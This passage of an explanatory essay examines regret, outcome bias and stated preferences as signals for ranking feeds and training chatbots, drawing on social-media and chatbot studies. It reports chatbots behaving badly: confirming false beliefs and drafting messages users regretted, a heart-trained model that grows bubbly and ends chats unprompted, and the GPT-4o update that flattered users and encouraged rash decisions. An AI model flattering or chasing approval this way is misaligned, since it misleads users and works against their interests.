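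The scale also mixes regret about a decision with harm that resulted from it. A patient who strongly approves of the decision in every other answer, but strongly agrees that it did a lot of harm, scores 20. Complications that no surgeon could have foreseen therefore count as regret. The Regret Elements Scale, which Joshua Buchanan and colleagues published in 2016, separates feeling bad about a decision from judging that another choice would have been better. A woman who has had a suffering old dog put down may feel terrible for months and still be certain that it was right. A company that wants to serve people's considered interests needs to measure the judgment more than the feeling.

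Some researchers ask about the decision process instead. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes an adapted questionnaire on which relatives say whether they wish the patient had taken more time to decide or had chosen another surgeon. Researchers could similarly ask chatbot users whether they wish the chatbot had asked more questions first. The answers should depend less on how things turned out.

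### Sound advice and bad luck

People judge decisions partly by their results, even when the person deciding could not have known them. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that has an 8% risk of killing the patient. Students rated the decision more highly if the patient survived than if he died, although the doctor knew the same facts either way.

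Suppose 2,000 people ask a chatbot about buying a coffee van. Half get sound advice, such as having a mechanic check the engine first, and the business works out for 80% of them. The other half get only praise, and the business works out for 40% of them. Suppose also that people judge the advice only by the result, so 5% of those whose business works out regret following it, compared with 60% of those whose business doesn't.

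| Advice | Turned out well | Turned out badly | All regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 people, 40 regrets | 200 people, 120 regrets | 160 |
| Poor | 400 people, 20 regrets | 600 people, 360 regrets | 380 |

Of the 540 regrets, 160 (30%) are about sound advice, and of the 1,460 people without regrets, 620 (42%) got poor advice. Regret is therefore a bad guide to whether the advice in any single conversation was sound. But people regretted sound advice less often than poor advice (16% versus 38%), so a reward model trained on thousands of these answers could learn to favor sound advice.

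Averaging regret over many people doesn't show which advice is sound if bad luck is rare. Suppose 1,000 travelers follow advice to buy a $50 medical policy, and another 1,000 follow advice to skip it. Ten people in each group fall ill and each face a $20,000 hospital bill, which the policy covers. Buying is sound advice because going without costs $200 per person on average. But if 99 of the healthy policyholders regret buying the policy and all ten uninsured patients regret skipping it, the advice to buy produces about ten times as many regrets.

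A company could correct this by measuring how strongly people regret a choice. If people rate their regret at 5 out of 100 for a wasted premium and 100 for a ruinous hospital bill, total regret is 495 for the sound advice and 1,000 for the poor advice. A yes-or-no question about regret, like a thumbs-down button, doesn't record how strong the regret is.

Learning how things ended also changes what people think they could have known. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who learned the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know it. Because of this hindsight bias, the van owner may blame the chatbot for not predicting an engine fault that was unlikely when they talked. Chat logs can partly correct for this because they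 preserve what he told the chatbot, so a reader who doesn't know about the engine fault could judge the advice on that information alone.

People can also talk themselves out of regret. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products and then let them choose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that part of this shift may not be real, because a choice also reveals preferences that the first ratings measured poorly. But to the extent that people do justify their choices afterwards, a regret survey will miss some bad advice. Someone who has resigned and can't get his job back, for example, could easily persuade himself that he was right to leave.

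What people say they regret also depends on when they are asked. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) recounts Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec's finding that people mostly regret things they did in the short term and things they failed to do in the long term. A survey the next morning would therefore pick up regret about an hour of unwanted videos, but probably not about never having learned the guitar. Using such surveys to train a chatbot would bias its advice toward caution. If it told everyone to stay in their jobs, few would regret it within a month, and no company will wait twenty years to find out who wishes they had left.

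### Regretted scrolling, posts and videos

Guo and colleagues followed 17 Android users for a week in the summer of 2024 to learn which parts of an app people regret using. In a sample of phone sessions, a prompt asked participants why they had opened each app, and their phones then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight in the evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their regret about each use of an app from 1 to 7. The researchers chose the evening because they thought people needed time to reflect.

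Participants rated 3,946 uses of an app. They most regretted the ones they had begun with no specific goal, followed by those begun to browse social media. They had fewer regrets about looking for entertainment or information, fewer still about communicating with others, and fewest about getting things done.

To see what people did inside five social media apps, the researchers had GPT-4o sort 34,313 screenshots by activity. In a test, its labels matched the researchers' own 79% of the time. Participants were most likely to regret sessions spent mainly on recommended content or comments, and less likely to regret searching and sending messages. After the researchers accounted for intention, activity and time spent, the choice of app made no statistically significant difference to regret, though the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.058).

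Cho and colleagues had found something similar in *Reflect, not Regret* (2021). According to Guo and colleagues, people in that study regretted using passive features such as feeds more than active ones such as messaging, and also regretted getting sidetracked by recommended content when they had come for something else.

Guo's team found that getting sidetracked added little to people's regret. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 5 is mild regret, sessions that people began in order to communicate averaged 2.87 when they did nothing else and 3.02 when they also drifted into other activities. Drifting was common, since only 37% of the screenshots from these sessions showed people communicating. Sessions that people began in order to browse social media averaged 3.95, slightly below neutral, although their median rating was 5.

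One participant was less likely to regret using Facebook when taking a deliberate break than when avoiding other work, which fits the guilt that Reinecke and Hofmann found among procrastinators. Guo and colleagues suggest that apps should ask people why they opened them, but asking dozens of times a week may itself make aimless use more noticeable and more embarrassing. The 17 participants were also unusual, since fifteen had at least a four-year degree and all were willing to have their screens recorded. They were not randomly assigned feeds, so boredom or procrastination may have caused both the scrolling and the regret.

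People also regret things they post. Yang Wang and colleagues studied this in 2011 with interviews, diaries and surveys of 569 American Facebook users. Participants regretted posts about sensitive topics, posts with strong sentiment, and posts that contained lies or revealed secrets. Many had posted while very emotional or drunk, or hadn't foreseen who would see the post. This regret is easier to interpret than regret about a feed, because the user clearly chose to post and can point to the post they regret. A product could use it to decide when to suggest waiting before posting. But the regret often depends on who happened to read the post, which is partly luck.

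Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) has a much larger sample. Volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report videos they regretted watching. Of the 37,380 people who installed it, only 1,662 (about 4%) filed any reports. They filed 3,362 between July 2020 and May 2021.

Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they watched on YouTube's recommendation, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla emphasizes that 71% of the reports were about recommended videos, but that share means little by itself, because YouTube says recommendations account for about 70% of viewing time. The reported videos had a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for videos the volunteers had watched shortly before, so a system that promoted whatever was gaining views fastest would have favored the reported videos.

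The volunteers chose to join a campaign that blamed YouTube's algorithm for serious harm, so they may have been quicker than other viewers to report its recommendations. Mozilla acknowledges that they may differ from other viewers and that many things affect whether somebody files a report. It also deliberately left "regret" undefined. Someone who reports a racist video may be objecting to the video more than regretting a choice. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that roughly 12% of the videos broke YouTube's rules badly enough that YouTube shouldn't host or recommend them. The other reports presumably reflect a mixture of annoyance, disagreement and real regret, and a model trained on all the reports would learn to predict that mixture.

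### Regret in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in what people wrote to the chatbot Claude. They used models to analyze about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs are false, his value judgments aren't authentically his own or his actions go against his values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for evidence of "actualized" disempowerment, meaning that the harm had happened.

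| Kind | Potential for harm | Severe example | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot supports false or unfounded claims | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | The user acts on a false belief or becomes convinced of it |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | The user adopts its view, then regrets or disowns it |
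| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot | The user has it make decisions in many areas of life | The user acts on its guidance, then expresses regret or resentment, or recognizes that the act wasn't really his own choice |

A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as those about debugging code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,000 or so. It rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

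Evidence of actual harm was rarer. The model found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. The belief cases included users who had accepted conspiracy theories, some of whom had ended relationships because of them. Most users in the belief cases still held their new beliefs. In the action cases, many users had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot wrote, and then told the chatbot things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

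The researchers checked Opus's ratings of potential against one person's labels for 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every label except "none". The small model also wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations in which Opus would have found moderate or severe potential.

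The checks on actual harm were much weaker. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of examples. They argue that false alarms must be rare because the model flagged so few conversations, about 270 (0.018% of 1.5 million). But the model checked for harmful actions among roughly 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a false-alarm rate of about 2% in that group would be enough to produce all 270. The model likely missed cases too, because people who regret a message a week later may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low for this reason.

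### Thumbs-up ratings and a circular result

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on about 560,000 other conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of all the ratings, 80% were a thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, whether to beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern held across subject areas, so differences in how generously people rate subjects such as relationships and coding don't fully explain it.

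This is a serious problem for anyone who trains on immediate ratings, but it doesn't prove that people prefer the harmful replies. The ratings cover whole conversations, some more than a hundred exchanges long, so a user may have liked something else in them. Users also didn't rate any alternative replies. The man with the coffee van gave praise a thumbs-up, but he might have done the same for a friendly reply that asked about the engine.

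Sharma and colleagues did compare alternative replies in a separate test, but with a reward model instead of users. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a harmful answer, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Harmful replies didn't become much more or less common among its picks when it had more replies to choose from. The reward model therefore didn't favor harmful replies, as users apparently do, but it didn't select against them either. The model used to identify harmful replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

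Among conversations where the researchers found evidence of actual harm, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had acted on the chatbot's guidance and come to regret it got far fewer. People may rate a chatbot accurately once they have seen the consequences of its advice, which would support using hindsight feedback, but these ratings alone don't establish that.

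But this result is largely circular. An action counts as harmful, according to the table of categories, only if the user expresses regret or something close to it. People who have just told a chatbot they regret listening to it will naturally rate it badly. The category for false beliefs doesn't require regret, and those conversations got good ratings. The contrast may therefore come from the definitions rather than any difference between believing bad advice and acting on it.

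Suppose 1,000 people send messages that a chatbot wrote for them. A hundred come back and say they regret it, and 30% of them give the conversation a thumbs-up. The other 900 don't mention regret, and 85% of them give a thumbs-up. Overall, 79.5% give a thumbs-up, which is about average. A study that counts only the hundred who said they regretted it would report 30% and conclude that ratings fall sharply when people act on a chatbot's words.

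Researchers could avoid this by selecting people based on what they did rather than how they felt about it. For instance, they could find everyone who told the chatbot they had sent its message, including people who never came back to complain, and ask them a few weeks later whether they were glad they had sent it. They could then compare the answers with the original thumbs-up ratings.

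## Feeds ranked by what users say they value

People can regret a video only after watching it, but a feed has to rank videos before anyone watches them. Some researchers have therefore asked people which posts they want to see, or would ideally want to see, and ranked posts by the answers. For years, large platforms have done something similar by surveying a few users about single posts and predicting how everyone else would answer.

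### One article, recommended two ways

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to.

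The researchers set aside ten of the articles and trained two models for each, one to predict a person's actual wish to read it and one to predict the ideal wish. The models used only what the person had said about reading or saving the other 42 articles. Their predictions were off by about 25 points on average. Still, the article they ranked highest was among the person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for an article picked at random.

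In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. They were randomly assigned to receive the article they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or any of the ten. Everyone rated the recommendation and said whether they wanted to read the article. They then all read it, regardless of their answer, and rated it again.

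Both kinds of personal recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. To compare the two kinds, Khambatta and colleagues looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two models had picked different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

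| Measure | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected to be better off for the recommendation | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

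The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.37 SD in how much better off people felt after reading. That is about six times the effect of leaving Facebook, but it measures people's opinion of one article rather than how they felt about their lives.

The benefit would also be smaller if people were free to ignore the recommendation. In the experiment, the alternative to the recommended article was one picked at random from the ten, and 60% of the people with an ideal recommendation preferred the random article. Suppose those who refuse the recommendation read something they would rate at 3.0 for making them better off. Using the formula from Anwar and colleagues, the ideal recommender scores 0.40 × 3.91 + 0.60 × 3.0 = 3.36, and the actual one scores 0.52 × 3.20 + 0.48 × 3.0 = 3.10. The ideal recommender's lead falls from 0.71 points to 0.26.

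An ordinary feed would probably offer fewer chances to help, too. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for reading them differed widely, and even then the two models often agreed on which to recommend. But a large platform has much more data about each user, so it could probably predict ideal preferences more accurately.

### Considered interests or respectable answers

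Most people would agree that a sensible adult reads personal finance tips rather than gossip, so participants may have said that the tips made them better off because it sounded like the right answer. The ratings before and after reading give some reason to suspect this. The ideal recommendation was ahead by 0.69 points before participants read the article and by 0.71 afterwards, so reading it barely changed the gap. People may have predicted the benefit accurately, or they may have been rating the type of article both times.

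Participants said they enjoyed the ideal articles less, which is some evidence that they weren't just praising whatever looked worthy, though it isn't embarrassing to admit that financial advice is dull. They also said they would pay 35 cents a month more for the ideal recommendations, which would be stronger evidence if they had actually had to pay.

All these answers came within minutes of reading, so they are immediate ratings, even though the questions sound reflective. A better test would be to ask people a month later whether they had used any of the tips. A test with one article also can't show whether people would start to ignore self-improvement recommendations after months of receiving them. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. They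 want recommenders to give more weight to what people think they should watch, but they advise against dropping behavioral data altogether, because people often can't explain what they like.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users saw the tweets in a shuffled order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

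Users rated the tweets from the engagement feed only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. The engagement feed's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 SD, or 0.75 SD among political tweets) and left users feeling worse about the opposing political side.

People barely prefer the tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed to those in a chronological feed, but the ranking has a much larger effect on how much they use Twitter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running comparison in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The chronological feed does have one advantage when users are asked which tweets they prefer, because they deliberately chose the accounts in it.

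Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and the ten highest-scoring of the user's twenty or so tweets made up the new feed. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It also had less hostility between political camps, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. A Democrat would have seen fewer tweets from Republicans insulting Democrats, but roughly as many from Democrats insulting Republicans. The new feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

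Nobody used this feed. Part of its success was to be expected, since someone who is angered by a tweet will probably also say she doesn't want more like it. The pool of tweets was also small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Users might welcome polite posts from political opponents if the pool contained more of them.

Because the scale had only three answers, many tweets tied, and the simulation broke the ties at random. If a user said "yes" to fourteen tweets, for example, it picked ten of them. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favor of tweets without political hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see more tweets from their own political side. So a platform could make a feed less hostile without going against what its users said they wanted.

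### Why party differs from race and religion

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found almost the opposite pattern on Facebook. It argues that snap decisions are more prejudiced than careful ones, so an algorithm trained on fast scrolling will learn prejudices people wouldn't act on if they stopped to think.

The laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. In their first experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers had assigned at random to suggest a race and gender. People given five minutes and a fast countdown were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. With fifteen minutes, the gap was 1.4 points. But when 753 white men did the same task, the gap was slightly smaller under time pressure (0.5 against 0.8 points), and neither figure was statistically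 significant.

In the Facebook study, 662 American users went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed while interviewers watched over a shared screen. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Facebook ranked posts by people of another race lower than these ratings justified. Posts by people of the user's own race that were rated in the bottom quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by people of another race that were rated in the second quarter. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no detectable bias. Agan and colleagues found the same pattern among Hindus and Muslims in India.

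Ranking by stated wishes would therefore show people more posts from people of other races and religions but fewer from supporters of the other political party. Milli and colleagues suggest that people avoid political opponents on reflection as well as on impulse. Alternatively, people may be embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they would rather skip a Black friend's posts, but not embarrassed to say the same about a Republican's.

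Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed. That helps their case, but a person can want to look decent in front of an interviewer without knowing what the study is about. They also argue that embarrassment should have affected the answers about friend suggestions just as much. This is less convincing, because the interviewers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, and hardly anyone would be ashamed to answer that. Until someone separates the two explanations, it remains unclear whether a feed ranked by stated wishes would give people what they want or what they are willing to say they want.

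### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Behavior can be hard to interpret, which gives platforms a practical reason to ask users what they value. Meta reports, for instance, that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they used surveys about individual items. YouTube asks people what they thought of a video. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram whether a short video was entertaining or funny. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose examples include smaller services such as Dailymotion, calls the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive".

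The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. Workshop participants said that people almost always choose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also test different wordings until the answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with misinformation. A company that picks its question this way can't cite the answers as independent proof that users share its view of quality.

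Bakhshi and colleagues describe how Meta predicts survey answers for people who never saw the survey. For the question about returning for more posts like the one just shown, they count "likely" and "very likely" as 1, count "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as 0, and leave out neutral answers. They then fit a weighted sum of facts about the viewer and the video, and convert the total into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−total), the same function a reward model applies to the gap between two scores.

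Suppose the total starts at −1, and the formula adds the chance that the viewer will finish the video, plus 2 if he has saved videos on the topic before. A plumbing video that the man has a 45% chance of finishing, on a topic he has saved before, gets −1 + 0.45 + 2 = 1.45, or 81%. A prank video with a 60% chance gets −1 + 0.60 = −0.40, or 40%. (These weights are invented, and the real formula has many more inputs.)

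Meta moves a video up the feed if the probability is above 76% and down if it is below 38%. The plumbing video would rise, and the prank video would stay where it was. Meta set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the predictions above it are right, and the lower one so that about 60% of those below it are right. So viewers would have said they'd come back for roughly four in ten of the videos it moves down.

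This method uses a small sample of answers (Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708) to make predictions for every user, but the prediction for a person who never answered depends largely on behavior. If two men have the same viewing history, but one is content with how he spends his evenings and the other is ashamed of it, the formula will give both the same score.

### What a correlation of 0.2 allows

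One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. The predictions therefore account for about 4% of the variation in the answers (0.2 squared is 0.04).

Suppose viewers would call half of all clips worth their time, and a model labels half of all clips as good. If the correlation between its labels and viewers' judgments is 0.2, viewers would approve of 60% of the clips labeled good and 40% of the rest. The model would be right about a given clip six times in ten, hardly better than a coin toss, so its labels would be no use for judging whether the man had spent his evening well.

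A feed can still benefit from predictions that correlate at 0.2 with users' answers, because it chooses among many clips. Suppose the app has 100 candidate clips and shows the ten with the highest predictions. If the predictions follow a bell curve, those ten average about 1.7 SD above the mean. Their expected answers are then 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34 SD above average, about as large as the gap in feeling better off that Khambatta and colleagues found. With perfect predictions, the gain would be 1.7 SD, five times as large.

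Some of the shortfall comes from noise in people's answers. If the answers have a reliability of 0.5, even a model that predicted people's settled opinions perfectly would correlate with those answers at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5).

The 0.34 SD improvement is also only an improvement in survey answers. If those answers correlate at 0.5 with people's considered interests, and the predictions are related to those interests only through the answers, the gain in considered interests is 0.17 SD. It could be zero if the model has mainly learned which users rate cat videos highly. Several platforms said that the same model's performance varied between subjects, such as cats and politics, and that they might need to collect extra answers on subjects where it performed badly.

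Meta did better than 0.2 when predicting whether viewers would say a Facebook video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches its old rule identified and 63.2% of those its new model identified. Together with Meta's other published accuracy figures, these imply a correlation of about 0.41 between the new model's yes-or-no predictions and viewers' answers, compared with about 0.14 for the old rule. They also imply that viewers reported a match for about 39% of videos, so always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule (59.5%).

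### Results on live platforms

Meta tested the new model on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings show that the change did what Meta intended, but they can't show that Meta asked the right survey question, because the model had learned to predict answers to that same question.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports a seven-day test on another short-video platform in which both questionnaire satisfaction and watch time rose. It interprets the extra watch time as a sign of "sustained user value". A week is too short to establish that, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions can result from either better videos or ones that are harder to stop watching.

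In the fourteen-day test by Bakhshi and colleagues, viewers marked videos as "not interested" 2.6% less often, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. Before that test, the researchers checked which survey answers helped predict whether someone would return the next day. Answers to their own question raised the accuracy of the prediction from 78% to 83%, but answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't raise it. A company that kept only the surveys that predict return visits would therefore drop the question that comes closest to measuring users' endorsement.

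Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one survey-based model that was associated with long-term retention, though other surveys weren't, and they knew of no clear public evidence of the association. If companies try many questions and keep the ones associated with retention, it isn't surprising that the surveys they still use show that association.

Short tests can also be misleading about retention. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality scores for a random group of users, who were slightly more active after a month but less active after two years. Both cases involve scores for the quality of posts rather than surveys, but a survey-based ranking could just as easily do badly in a two-week test and increase retention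 later.

Changes to ranking typically shift broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Such small effects are to be expected if leaving Facebook altogether improves people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a new ranking with the old one after six months and found no difference in well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, that survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 SD, so it is fairly good evidence that the change had little effect on well-being.

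Questions about specific experiences work better than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, users reported 2% less negative comparison with other people, but their general well-being didn't change. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to make teenagers happier overall.

### Six months with a different feed

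Researchers outside the companies can now test feeds too, with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved politically hostile posts down the feed on X for ten days. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

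In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months. Two alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fifth added news from credible outlets.

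On average, the new feeds reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. At least on X, then, the company's own ranking didn't maximize the time users spent, and a feed could be designed for another purpose without losing them.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of this difference came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two most effective ways to reduce hostility between the parties, but the feed that moved outrage down reduced it about as much without a significant drop in reported experience.

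The trial found no effect on well-being. But if it measured well-being about as precisely as hostility, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 SD or larger, a threshold more than half the size of the effect of quitting Facebook. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change what people saw on their phones, which would have diluted any benefit. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

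None of these five feeds ranked posts by what each user had said they valued. *Bonsai* (2025), a prototype that builds feeds from users' written intentions, comes closer, but only 15 people tried it, for a median of 11 days. A longer trial would have to keep asking people what they thought of their feed, and few people answer such questions. Stray and colleagues put a question in people's feeds every week, such as whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They found no significant effects and suspect that too few people replied. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), which describes a news service built for such experiments, also reports very low response to the service's weekly surveys. The service's developers are considering paying readers to answer.

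## Language models trained on ratings and on hindsight

Companies that run chatbots have as much trouble getting feedback from users as companies that run feeds do. Users of Meta's chatbot can give a reply a heart, or "Love" reaction, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the chatbot to earn more of these reactions despite their rarity.

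### Training for hearts

The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week, even after adjusting for the number of messages each user sent on the first day. But people who already enjoy the chatbot will probably give hearts and come back, so this link doesn't show that replies that get hearts cause people to return.

A reward model learned from a million replies to predict how likely a user was to give a reply a heart. It was very good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten chatbot versions, its average score for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

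Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. In all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 to one for safety, but they set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The starting rate was about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies, so the 28% increase added about 28 hearts per 100,000 replies.

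The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The version with a weight of 0.3 also began to end conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model gave proper refusals lower scores, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

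Han and colleagues think a weight of 0.1 strikes a healthy balance, and a warmer chatbot may well be better. But they counted heart reactions and didn't ask users later whether the warmer replies had helped them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

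The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores hard questions about the coffee van 0.3 points above praise for it, and that three changes each shift the difference by 0.12 points in favour of praise. After any two of the changes, the questions still score 0.06 points higher. After all three, praise scores 0.06 points higher, so training makes praise more common.

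OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The company had no test for flattery then, and the model did well on its other automated tests. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, judging by their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The trial with users was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both in training the model and in deciding to release it.

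It is still unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from a version trained without the new signal. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o was popular with users largely because it learned which of two replies they preferred. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. Early versions of the model that relied heavily on these choices scored hardly any better on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

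Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o, a small group of users begged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the model, and that OpenAI considered users' liking for its warmth when developing later models. The users who begged to keep it had far longer to think about the model than someone pressing a thumbs-up button. Their loyalty could be reflective endorsement of a model that helped them, or an attachment created by its warmth. In either case, they would give the same answer to a survey asking whether they were glad to have used it.

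### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both now say they want more than immediate approval. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent and clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said ChatGPT should help people think through a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend instead of answering it for them. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness.

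In March 2026, OpenAI explained its Model Spec, a rulebook for how models should behave, and described a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. To apply this rule, the company needs some way to tell which time is beneficial. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo says she wants ChatGPT to deliver the most value of any app without taking the most time, but also wants it to be a place people come every day.

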